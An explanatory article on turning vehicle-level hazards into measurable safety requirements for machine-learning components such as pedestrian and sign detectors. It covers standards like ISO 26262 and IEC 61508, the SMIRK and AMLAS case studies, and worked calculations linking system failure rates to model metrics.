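# Robustness, uncertainty handling and interpretability as software safety requirements for machine-learning systems

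## How safety standards specify software, and what a learned component is

A machine-learning (ML) component, or learned component, is a software component whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data. Safety engineers want such components to be robust, handle uncertainty and be interpretable. Some driver-assistance systems use one to recognise pedestrians in camera images, where a wrong output can kill someone. Software safety engineering predates these components and relies on engineers writing a specification of what a program must do, then checking the program against it. An ML component learns its behaviour from examples, so there is often no such specification for its central task.

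### Functional safety and four standards

The industrial standard IEC 61508 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) repeats these definitions for AI. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electronic and software systems working correctly. For example, a sensor and a controller that open a valve before a boiler bursts provide functional safety, whereas a thick wall around the boiler makes it safer without relying on such systems.

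The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) uses a pressure vessel to illustrate a complete safety requirement. To keep the vessel from rupturing, a valve should open within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, and this function must cut the risk by a factor of 150. A hazard analysis establishes what the function must do, and a risk assessment establishes how dependably it must do it.

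Safety standards differ by industry. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems across industry. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles and deals with hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) in cars. It deals with functional insufficiencies, which are shortfalls in what a system can do that may cause harm even when nothing has broken and the code is as designed. DO-178C sets objectives for developing aircraft software. The US FAA circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as one acceptable way, but not the only one, to show compliance with airworthiness rules. Standards bodies have since added documents specific to AI.

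### From a hazard to a line of code

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the complete safety engineering of one small system, SMIRK, which automatically brakes a car when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. Its developers released its code, data and assurance argument, which is a structured case, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

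The chain starts with a hazard analysis. The SMIRK team identified two kinds of hazard in a workshop. The first is that the system misses a pedestrian and fails to brake, which is very severe, although the driver can still brake. The second is that it brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team called ghost braking. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

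Engineers derive a safety goal for the whole vehicle from each hazard. For ghost braking, the goal could be that the car shall not brake hard without cause. They then derive system requirements from these goals. SMIRK's top requirement is that it shall start emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" addresses missed pedestrians, and the "only if" addresses ghost braking.

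Next comes the division of labour among pieces of software. One piece, the radar logic, has to work out the time to collision with whatever object the radar has found, and to alert the rest of the system when that time drops below four seconds. This is a software requirement, and a programmer can turn it into code almost word for word:

time to collision = distance to the object ÷ closing speed

If the closing speed is zero, the division fails, so the programmer checks the divisor first. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), the software part of ISO 26262, lists this check among its examples of defensive technique.

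Testing is the last step in the chain, and anyone who has read the requirement can work out the correct result of a test in advance. In an illustrative case, a car approaches an object at 15 metres per second. At 45 metres the time to collision is 3 seconds, so the radar logic must raise the alert. At 75 metres the time is 5 seconds, and the logic must not raise the alert.

Engineers draw this sequence as a V and call it the V-model. The left arm runs down from the safety goals through the system requirements, software requirements and design to the code at the bottom. The right arm runs up through tests of single units of code, the units joined together, the complete software and finally the vehicle. Each stage of testing checks the specification at the same height on the left arm. ISO 26262 uses the V-model as its reference process. According to *ISO 26262*, a guide to the standard by the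 software company itemis, engineers must document a traceable line from safety goal to test case. An assessor can then ask which hazard the divisor check addresses.

Some evidence supports the emphasis on specification. IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, mostly in chemical plants and machinery, which attributed the primary cause to the specification in 44 per cent of cases and to design and implementation in another 15 per cent. The sample is small and none of the incidents involved a learned component, but the finding explains why safety engineers tend to ask first where the requirement is written down.

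### What an integrity level governs

An integrity level is a grade that sets how rigorously a function must be developed and checked. Industry uses safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, carmakers use ASIL A to D, and aircraft software has design assurance levels (DAL) E to A, each listed from least to most strict. For cars, the grade follows from three judgements about each hazard. *Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, Borg and Englund, 2018) describes these as severity, exposure (how often to expect the hazard) and control (how likely somebody is to prevent the harm).

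The level sets a numerical target for random hardware failures, such as a corroded contact or a worn-out chip. The risk-reduction bands below are from IEC, and the failure probabilities are from *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand.

| Level | Risk reduction factor | Average probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, in continuous use |
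|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The second and third columns are two ways of writing the same thing. A protective function that fails once in a hundred demands lets through one in a hundred of the accidents it should prevent, so it reduces the risk a hundredfold. In IEC's example, a hazard would kill one person about every 10 years without the function. A SIL 1 function with a reduction factor of 80 lengthens that interval to about 800 years.

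Software does not wear out. A mistake in a program remains until somebody corrects it, and it causes a failure whenever the triggering inputs occur. Engineers call this a systematic failure, meaning one that follows deterministically from a cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the process or the documentation. Failure rates are poorly suited to describing such failures. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that the reliability measures in the table mainly cover hardware, and that for software the integrity level guides the choice of techniques for specifying, programming and testing.

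For each ASIL, the tables in ISO's software part mark a method as highly recommended, recommended, or neither. Low complexity and strong typing are highly recommended at all four levels. Defensive techniques such as the divisor check are recommended at ASIL A and B and highly recommended at C and D. DO-178C grades rigour by the number of objectives a developer has to meet. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists 71 for level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, 26 for level D and none for level E. So ASIL D, applied to a program, means that its engineers must specify, write and test it with the greatest care the standard requires, but it does not give a rate at which the program may fail.

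### Learning from labelled data

SMIRK's radar logic can detect that an object is three seconds away, but it can't identify the object. A second component, the pedestrian detector, uses the camera image to determine whether the object is a pedestrian. This component is learned because nobody knows how to write a rule that picks out people from the roughly 361,000 pixels in each 752 by 480 image. Borg and colleagues trained a neural network to do it by supervised learning, the method behind most learned components.

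Supervised learning begins with labelled data, which are inputs paired with the right answers. For SMIRK, an input is a camera image and the answer is a box around the pedestrian, recorded as the box's centre position, width and height. The team scripted 4,928 simulated scenes of people crossing the road or walking along it, plus 100 scenes with objects such as cones and spheres, and the simulator supplied the labels.

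The network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. SMIRK uses a standard network design, YOLOv5s, with about 7.5 million weights. The network takes an image and outputs boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1 that is meaningless until the network has been trained.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, and this measure is the loss. SMIRK uses a common one, binary cross-entropy. If the label y is 1 for a pedestrian and 0 for anything else, and the network's score is p, then

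loss = −[ y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p) ]

For a real pedestrian (y = 1), a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives about 2.30, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a slight doubt does. The training program takes a small batch of images, eight at a time for SMIRK, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss. It changes each weight slightly in that direction and moves on to the next batch. SMIRK's training went through its data ten times. The result is a set of weights with a low average loss over the training images. The procedure is designed only to lower this loss, and no step produces a description of what a pedestrian looks like.

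When training ends, the engineers freeze the weights, so in use the network does arithmetic with fixed numbers and learns nothing further. The SMIRK team also chose a threshold of 0.448, and the software treats an object as a pedestrian only if its score is at least that high.

A network with millions of weights can fit its training images closely and still do badly on others. Developers therefore evaluate it on a held-out test set, which they do not use in training. The SMIRK team used different human figures for development and final verification. The development images showed a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a businessman, while the verification images showed a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. Engineers who had not helped to develop the model ran the test. The test score is still an estimate, and it holds for images like those in the test. Henriksson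 and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that the sample of data represents everything the component will encounter.

### A missed pedestrian with nothing broken

Engineers partly decide what range of conditions the component will meet. They specify the conditions they design a system for, such as roads, weather and light, in its operational design domain (ODD). SMIRK's ODD is deliberately small: single-lane asphalt roads in open country, clear daytime weather, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian.

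An illustrative accident inside that domain, with an invented score, could happen as follows. At noon, on an empty country road, a pedestrian in a wide poncho steps off the verge. The radar detects an object, and the radar logic correctly calculates a time to collision of three seconds. The camera image is sharp, but the network gives the pedestrian a score of 0.31. This is below the threshold of 0.448, so the software does not brake, and if the driver is looking elsewhere, the car hits the pedestrian.

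The detector in this car was not good enough at recognising people in ponchos. Investigators would find no broken part and no bug, because the code compared two numbers correctly and the weights are exactly those the developers released. The detector's weakness is a functional insufficiency, which falls outside ISO 26262 because that standard rests on the assumption that the intended function is safe and that danger comes from departures from it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers functional insufficiencies. Its examples of causes include a failure to perceive the surroundings correctly and a lack of robustness to varying sensor inputs or conditions, and it singles out machine learning as a technology to which they apply. An accident at dusk would need a different starting point for the investigation, because dusk is outside SMIRK's ODD and the system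 should not have been relied on at all.

Borg and colleagues cite a review of 217 studies on the certification of ML-based systems, which sorted the literature into five categories, including robustness, uncertainty and explainability. Robustness means keeping adequate performance when inputs are disturbed or conditions change. A robust detector would have found the pedestrian in the poncho despite the unfamiliar outline. Predictive uncertainty is a number or set attached to an output that indicates how far the output may be wrong. A good estimate would have marked this image as one on which not to trust the detector. Interpretability, which many standards call explainability, is the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs. It might have let an engineer notice before release that the detector depended on the outline of the legs.

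## Why conventional software requirements do not carry over to learned components

SMIRK's radar logic and its pedestrian detector run in the same program, but an assessor can check only the radar logic's requirement in the usual way. Its four-second rule determines the correct output for every distance and closing speed. A programmer can write the rule in a few lines, a colleague can read them, and a tester can confirm that each line has run. For different reasons, these checks do not work for the detector's requirement, which is to recognise pedestrians.

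### No complete specification

The V-model assumes that engineers state a requirement completely before they refine it. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) assessed the software requirements of ISO 26262 for learned components and doubt that anyone can completely specify what a pedestrian is. They offer two partial rules. Under the first, anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing, is very likely a pedestrian, but this leaves out someone in a wheelchair. Under the second, anything eight feet tall or taller is very likely not a pedestrian, but many shorter objects aren't pedestrians either. The first rule also needs a definition of a leg in terms of pixels, and no complete definition exists.

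Developers of learned components supply training examples instead of a written specification. ISO/IEC describes the choice of training data and loss function as replacing a formal specification, and lists the lack of a specification written in advance among five problems in verifying learned components. Salay and Czarnecki explain that examples are a poor substitute because a specification covers every input of a certain kind, possibly infinitely many, while a training set covers only the inputs in it and may not represent the others. For example, SMIRK's training images show nobody in a poncho, so they do not specify how the detector should respond to a person wearing one. Training does not verify the model either, because it adjusts the model until it fits the examples, and a good fit shows mainly that this adjustment worked.

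A failed test means something different for a learned component than for conventional software. When the radar logic gives a wrong answer for a known input, a programmer can find the mistake and remove it. Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262 as treating every such failure as serious at all four ASILs. A learned component usually gets some test images wrong even after successful training, so its developers have to decide which errors are tolerable, and how many.

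### No line from requirement to code

An assessor can trace the radar logic's check for a zero closing speed to the hazard that justifies it, but nobody assigned any of the detector's millions of weights to children or to people in dark clothes. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare American and European approaches to learned components in aircraft and note that people cannot interpret such weights. This limits direct links between a requirement and its implementation.

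Suppose the SMIRK team responds to the poncho accident by adding images of people in ponchos to the training data and retraining the detector. In a conventional program, the fix for one hazard would usually be a separate piece of code with its own tests. Retraining can change every weight, so the team cannot test the effect of the poncho images separately, and the new detector may be worse at finding children. ISO/IEC calls this problem non-separability. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, add that training twice on the same data can produce two different networks, because many settings of the weights give a low loss. That makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

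Code review is also harder for learned components. A reviewer can read the radar logic and notice that someone has divided speed by distance, but opening the detector's weights shows only millions of decimal numbers. Salay and Czarnecki point out that even without a specification, reviewers would recognise bad logic in a pedestrian detector if they could see it, because everybody knows what pedestrians look like. One of their examples is a detector that relies on the average brightness of the image. If the pedestrians in its training data mostly appeared in bright scenes, it would pass tests on similar data even though brightness has nothing to do with pedestrians.

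### What a passed test shows

Structural coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests runs. Statement coverage counts the statements that ran, and branch coverage counts the decision outcomes that occurred. If no test of the radar logic uses a closing speed of zero, branch coverage stays below 100 per cent and the tester can see what is missing. A network like SMIRK's performs essentially the same multiplications and additions on every image. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that every neuron (a small unit of calculation in the network) takes part to some degree on every input, so a single test can give 100 per cent coverage. For SMIRK, that test could be a picture of an empty road.

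Researchers have proposed substitutes for code coverage, such as neuron coverage, which counts the neurons that a set of tests activates strongly. The two safety experts whom Henriksson and colleagues interviewed considered the branch coverage of a network irrelevant and thought testers should measure how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. Two interviews are thin evidence, but the experts' concern bears on an assumption that programmers rarely need to state, which is that passing one test is evidence of how the software will handle similar inputs.

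At 15 metres per second, the radar logic should raise the alert at any distance below 60 metres. Testers can treat all those distances as one class, try one or two of them, and then test close to the boundary, at 59 and 61 metres. ISO 26262 lists both methods, and they work because the same lines of code handle 30 and 45 metres. More generally, ISO/IEC explains that testing ordinary software is efficient because the structure of the program corresponds to some degree to that of the problem. Most learned components lack this correspondence.

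Two images that look alike to a person can get very different scores from a learned component. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, cite evidence that noise too slight for people to notice can make an image-recognition model give a wrong answer with high confidence. In an illustrative case, a detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.62 in one frame and 0.39 in the next, after a cloud has dimmed the scene a little. The second score is below the threshold of 0.448, and a tester could not have known from the code to look for a boundary there. The network's arithmetic is deterministic, so each frame would get the same score again, but ISO/IEC lists non-predictability among its five problems because people often cannot tell in advance what a learned component will output.

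### Errors that look like answers

A conventional program can often detect that something is wrong. The radar logic checks its divisor and could also reject a negative distance. Salay and Czarnecki find that range checks still work on learned components, but that plausibility checks and external monitors work only for what a partial specification covers. The image of the pedestrian in the poncho has the right number of pixels, all with legal values. The detector outputs a low score, which is also the correct output for a traffic cone, so the rest of the software cannot distinguish the two cases.

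Errors can also become more frequent after release. ISO/IEC's list includes drift, which arises because training data reflect the time when developers collected them, while clothes and the things people ride or push along a road keep changing. The rule for calculating time to collision does not go out of date in this way.

### How much of ISO 26262 survives

Salay and Czarnecki tried to put a number on the damage. They counted 83 methods in the software part of ISO 26262 (the 2011 edition) and looked at two groups. Verification methods, such as inspection and formal proof, check a design or program against its specification. Testing methods run the program. For each method they judged whether engineers could still use it if one support were missing, either the specification or an interpretable implementation. They then calculated a score for each ASIL:

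score = total weight of the methods still usable ÷ total weight of all methods in the group

A highly recommended method has a weight of 2 and a recommended one a weight of 1. A hypothetical group with three highly recommended and two recommended methods would have a total weight of 8. If one highly recommended and both recommended methods remained usable, the group's score would be 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. The published scores are averages over the four ASILs, and the scores barely differ between levels.

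| Missing support | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| Specification (the implementation is interpretable) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Interpretability (a specification is available) | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Losing the specification makes about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods unusable. Losing interpretability makes about three quarters of the verification methods unusable but hardly affects testing, because a tester can run a program without understanding it. SMIRK's detector lacks both a specification and interpretability, a combination that Salay and Czarnecki did not score. A method that is unusable without one of these is also unusable without both, so the detector can score at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. These scores are based on Salay and Czarnecki's own yes-or-no judgements, and they measure how many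 methods remain usable, not how much safety is lost.

In their earlier paper with Queiroz, they sorted methods by how well they transfer to learned components. Of 75 techniques, 34 apply to single units of software, and they found that about 40 per cent of these 34 do not apply to learned components at all. One example is the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, because a network has no such names. Most of the techniques that transfer unchanged are black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs, while others need adapting. Henriksson and colleagues counted 27 of the 34 as highly recommended at ASIL D and listed seven that need adaptation, including inspection, static code analysis and branch coverage. Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard should require that a technique's purpose be met, instead of prescribing its details. The purpose of the naming rule,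 for instance, is to help people understand the program.

Kuwajima and colleagues, three engineers at the car-parts maker DENSO, approached the problem from the model's side. They identify four deficits in learned components:

- **Requirements specification:** nobody has fully defined the operating conditions or the desired behaviour.
- **Design specification:** engineers do not choose the weights, so there is no design to check them against.
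- **Interpretability:** engineers can observe the activity inside the network but cannot understand it.
- **Robustness:** small changes to the input can change the output drastically.

Kuwajima and colleagues compared these four deficits with SQuaRE, a general software quality standard separate from ISO 26262. SQuaRE defines quality through formulas whose elements can be counted. Functional correctness, for example, is 1 − A/B, where A is the number of incorrect functions and B the number of functions considered. For a pedestrian detector, B is unclear because finding a child with an umbrella could be a separate function or part of a larger one. A is also unclear if a slight change to the image reverses the result. They checked 366 such elements against the four deficits and found a problem in 20 of the 1,464 combinations, 15 of them involving missing requirements or missing robustness. The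 total is small partly because SQuaRE also covers matters such as security and ease of use, which depend less on how a component acquired its behaviour. The affected elements include those for correctness and failure rate, which matter most for safety.

### The entry on AI in IEC 61508

Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020) write in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* that IEC 61508 explicitly recommends against using AI algorithms. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chipmaker Analog Devices, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, marks AI as not recommended above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1.

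The entry is narrower than its reputation suggests. ISO/IEC reproduces its title as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it appears in a table of architectural techniques alongside graceful degradation and dynamic reconfiguration. Read literally, it covers AI that corrects faults in a system, which would exclude a pedestrian detector. ISO/IEC notes that the entry is under review for future editions. Analog Devices quotes a favourable passage from another part of the standard, which describes AI as an efficient aid to supervision in diverse channels of a system.

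A literal reading removes an obstacle for developers of a detector but gives them no method. ISO/IEC also reviewed each technique in IEC 61508-3 for AI elements that can comply with existing standards. Many carry over unchanged, including black-box testing, performance testing and configuration management. The techniques for programming languages and coding standards suit the supporting software that runs a model, but ISO/IEC considers them very difficult to apply to the model itself. It also considers formal verification hardly possible for a whole AI system. Its example of a case where system requirements are difficult to trace to software requirements is again a pedestrian in a wheelchair.

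### What the three properties replace

Robustness makes up for some of what a specification would settle between tested inputs. Salay and Czarnecki show how with invariants, which are changes to the input that should not affect the output. If F is the detector's classification, I is any image and g is a change such as a small sideways shift, the requirement is

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I

This is a statement about images that nobody has collected, which a training set cannot make.

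The need for predictive uncertainty, which is not among the four deficits Kuwajima and colleagues identify, follows from the error rate. Salay and colleagues conclude that developers must assume a learned component will fail from time to time, and that at high ASILs the surrounding software must tolerate these failures. It can do so only if something indicates when an output is doubtful. Interpretability gives reviewers some of the insight they would otherwise get from reading code.

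| Property | Conventional guarantee that is lost | What the property supplies in its place | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The specification settles the right output between tested inputs, and the code treats similar inputs alike | Evidence that performance stays adequate under stated disturbances and conditions | Good performance under changes nobody thought to state, or a correct answer to begin with |
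| Predictive uncertainty | Programmed checks can detect many inputs and results that the program cannot handle | A signal that an output may be wrong, which other software can use to choose a safer response | The right answer, or a warning when the model is confident and wrong |
| Interpretability | An assessor can trace each piece of code to a requirement, and a reviewer can read it | Evidence about what influenced an output, which can expose a wrong reason | A complete account of the model's behaviour, or a link from each weight to a requirement |

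The last column matters because the three properties together do not amount to a specification. If the detector gives people in ponchos a score of 0.31 in every light and from every angle, its output is very stable but always wrong. Explanations can mislead too. Salay and Czarnecki accept an explanation as a basis for assurance only if it describes the model's actual reasoning. They exclude justifications, which software learns to produce the way a person might defend the answer.

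### Whether existing standards are enough

Some engineers regard a learned component as ordinary software plus data and see no need for new standards. Radlak and colleagues, most of them at the safety consultancy exida, make a good case for keeping ISO 26262. The car industry has used it since 2011, whereas a new standard would take much work and might contradict existing ones. A learned component also runs on safety-related hardware and exchanges data with programmed software, so its developers have to follow ISO 26262 in any case. The standard also leaves room for interpretation. For example, it names the fault injection test without defining it in detail, so engineers can apply the test to a network by randomly altering its weights. Radlak and colleagues therefore assign each ML activity, such as specifying the data, to a document that ISO 26262 already requires.

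Two further points support this position. First, the missing specification comes from the task, since a programmer who wrote a pedestrian recogniser by hand would have no complete definition of a pedestrian either. Second, Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA agreed a method of compliance, within its existing framework, for a Collins Aerospace neural network function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots.

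The hazard analysis, documentation and change control in ISO 26262 carry over to learned components, but they don't establish whether a learned detector is good enough. Radlak and colleagues write that engineers cannot directly apply the existing verification techniques to ML algorithms, and they leave pass/fail criteria out of their proposal. A verification report can contain robustness results, but somebody still has to decide which disturbances to test and what result is sufficient. A hand-written recogniser would lack a complete specification, but reviewers could at least read its code.

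The altitude function was an easier case than a pedestrian detector because it is at DAL D and the pilot makes the decision. The network also replaced a slower algorithm that could presumably supply the right answer for any test input, and no such algorithm exists for pedestrians. Even so, Collins and the FAA had to work out new types of evidence. Existing standards are therefore enough to organise the work, but they need additional methods and criteria for the learned part.

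### Whether learned components should have safety functions at all

Others would keep learned components out of safety functions, mainly because safety engineering depends on simplicity. Analog Devices quotes the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who said that designers can make software so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. A network with 7.5 million weights is the second kind. An integrity level also means little if most of the verification methods behind it no longer work. ISO/IEC notes that some safety standards explicitly forbid AI. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, is developing a separate learning assurance process and initially accepts no learned items at DAL A or B.

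A programmed alternative to a learned component often exists. Salay and Czarnecki would require developers to look for one first, and to use machine learning only if programming cannot do the job acceptably. For example, "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete specification. Because pedestrians are obstacles, it is covered by "detect obstacles within 10 metres", which does have a complete specification and which a program with radar or lidar can meet. ISO/IEC mentions existing standards that similarly break person detection down into measurable functions, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a stated tolerance.

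This works for a slow warehouse vehicle, which can stop for anything. On a country road it would make a car brake hard for a traffic cone, and such ghost braking can be fatal. If a ban rules out the learned detector as well, the driver gets no automatic help. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers without assistance would hit 100 pedestrians over some period, and that the detector would prevent 80 of these collisions but cause 2 equally serious crashes through ghost braking. The ban would then result in 100 serious crashes instead of 22.

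A ban is therefore reasonable where engineers can specify an acceptable function completely, but can lead to deaths otherwise. Salay and Czarnecki describe a middle option, a safety envelope, in which a programmed component enforces a strict rule and the learned component only improves the system's behaviour within it. For example, a programmed obstacle detector could be responsible for avoiding collisions while a learned one helps to plan a smoother path around people. A safety envelope doesn't help SMIRK, whose safety function depends on telling pedestrians from other objects. The case for using a learned detector in SMIRK is strongest at low integrity levels, where an alert driver can still brake if the detector misses someone. It weakens at higher levels, where the standards require more of the methods that don't work for learned components.

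## From a hazard to a measurable requirement on the model

SMIRK must start emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Developers cannot test the pedestrian detector against this requirement, because the detector outputs only boxes and scores for single images. They need to know how many pedestrians it is allowed to miss, at what distance and in what light. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, surveyed the literature and found that little work had systematically derived such requirements from those of the whole system.

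### The requirements stage of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method from the University of York for building an assurance argument for an ML component. In its second stage, engineers translate the safety requirements on the component into requirements on the model. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates AMLAS on a stop-sign detector. ISO/PAS 8800 sets out its own derivation workflow for road vehicles.

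The engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be tolerable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this by the number of stop signs along 1,000 miles gives the tolerable probability of missing any one sign. The camera takes many frames of each sign, so the frame rate and the decision software determine in how many frames the detector has to find it. The braking distance determines how early. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements, although they do not publish the calculation behind the numbers:

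- The detector shall find a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- It shall report a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1 per cent of frames.
- It shall place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These would suit a programmed detector as well as a learned one. For the model, Paterson and colleagues replace them with mean average precision, a metric ML developers already use. It combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. They require a score of at least 0.90, and the same score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Experts then review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them to check whether it behaves safely.

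A combined metric is convenient, but it can hide a violation of one of its component requirements. A detector that raised no false alarms and drew perfect boxes, but found only 90 per cent of the signs, would score 0.90 despite missing the required 95 per cent. Paterson and colleagues accept that developers must show separately that the chosen threshold satisfies all three component requirements.

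AMLAS calls for at least performance and robustness requirements and excludes anything that does not affect operational safety. Engineers who want a requirement on uncertainty or interpretability therefore have to name the hazard it helps to control.

### Pedestrians at a crossing

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues from York and the car-parts maker Bosch applied a forerunner of AMLAS to a self-driving car. They started from the requirement that the car must stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and derived requirements for its object detector. When the car is 50 metres away, the detector must identify every pedestrian on the crossing or within a metre of it, miss each person in at most one frame out of five, and place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position.

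Gauerhof and colleagues explain each number. The camera takes 30 images a second, and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame, so an occasional miss does no harm. They judged 50 centimetres to be a sufficient safety margin. They consider 50 metres necessary for a comfortable stop from 60 km/h, assuming the car loses about 20 km/h every second on a damp road. At that rate, the car stops in three seconds. It would cover 50 metres in that time at a constant 60 km/h, but it covers only 25 metres if it brakes steadily, so the 50-metre figure includes a margin that they do not mention.

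None of these numbers comes from a tolerable accident rate. Pai (2025) makes this criticism in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, arguing that the York and Bosch team explain their choice of metrics and values but say little about how the values follow from safety objectives.

The example is more thorough about data. Gauerhof and colleagues wrote 14 requirements for the images, which had to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. One requires the box around a labelled pedestrian to contain the whole person. If a label left out an arm, a detector could pass the 50-centimetre test even though its real error was larger. Another limits the box to 10 per cent more than the smallest possible size, because huge boxes would label free road as pedestrians.

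They then checked JAAD, a public dataset of street videos from North America and Eastern Europe, against these requirements for use on British roads. The camera's resolution and position were suitable, but much else was missing:

- There were no British crossings.
- Nobody had a visible disability, carried an umbrella or ran.
- There was no fog, although fog was part of the ODD.
- Most pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres.

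A detector trained on JAAD had a log-average miss rate (the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates) of 29 per cent. The rate was 8 per cent for unobstructed pedestrians 100 to 200 pixels tall and 47 per cent for those 50 to 75 pixels tall. Distant people look small, so the detector was weakest at the distances where the requirement applies. The team could not test the one-in-five rule itself because they had no complete pipeline for processing video.

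### Tracing a number from the vehicle to the model

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, started from a tolerable failure rate. Their car uses a learned lane detector to stay in its lane on a US highway at 31 metres per second. The chain has three levels:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car shall stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
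| Perception | The error in the car's estimated sideways position shall not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Model | Accuracy shall be at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |

Recall is the share of real lane markings that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. Shahbeigi and colleagues found a conventional requirements template inadequate for the detector. It produces sentences such as "when lane markings are visible, the lane detector shall output the detected lane positions", which do not specify how often the detector may be wrong. Their own template has fields for the context, the metric, the threshold, the number of inputs to judge it on, the probability of failure and the confidence in the result.

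The step from perception to model is the weakest. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors tend to persist from frame to frame and calculate that the model may fail on at most 2.7 per cent of frames, an accuracy of 0.973. They then settle on 0.889, which allows failures on 11.1 per cent of frames, about four times as many. They base the lower figure on other safeguards in the system and offline test results, but leave the full derivation to later work, so an assessor can trace the requirement from vehicle to model but cannot recalculate the final figure. They also recognise that no accuracy figure covers a failure that recurs whenever a certain kind of input appears, so developers have to find and eliminate such failures.

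One proposal for robustness is to divide the operational design domain into partial domains, such as a highway in sunshine and the same highway in rain, and attach performance requirements to each. Engineers add domains until they have covered every condition that affects the model, which includes the state of the road surface but probably not air temperature. Pai suggests treating robustness failures as part of the model's overall error, because in conventional aircraft software a lack of robustness counts as a flaw in the requirements. Both proposals require engineers to state the conditions first, but only separate results for each domain show where a detector is weak.

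### One frame and one pedestrian

At 30 frames per second, a car travelling at 70 km/h moves about 65 centimetres between frames. Missing a pedestrian in one frame does little harm if the detector finds the person in the next few. Software can combine the results from these frames before it decides.

Pai, a NASA contractor, works out what this means for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 frames and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of them, so it misses the sign if the detector fails in 7 or more. If the detector misses the sign in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, then

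P(system misses the sign) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to k = 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 12. For p = 0.1, the system misses a sign with a probability of about 0.00005, or one sign in 20,000. The system meets its objective for p up to about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which allows the detector to miss a sign in a tenth of all frames.

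Combining frames also reduces false alarms. Paterson and colleagues allow a false stop sign in just under 1 per cent of frames, which at 30 frames per second could mean one about every three seconds. A car that braked each time would be dangerous, but a rule such as requiring detections in six out of twelve frames removes nearly all isolated errors. The rule does not help with a poster of a person at the roadside, which may cause a false detection in every frame.

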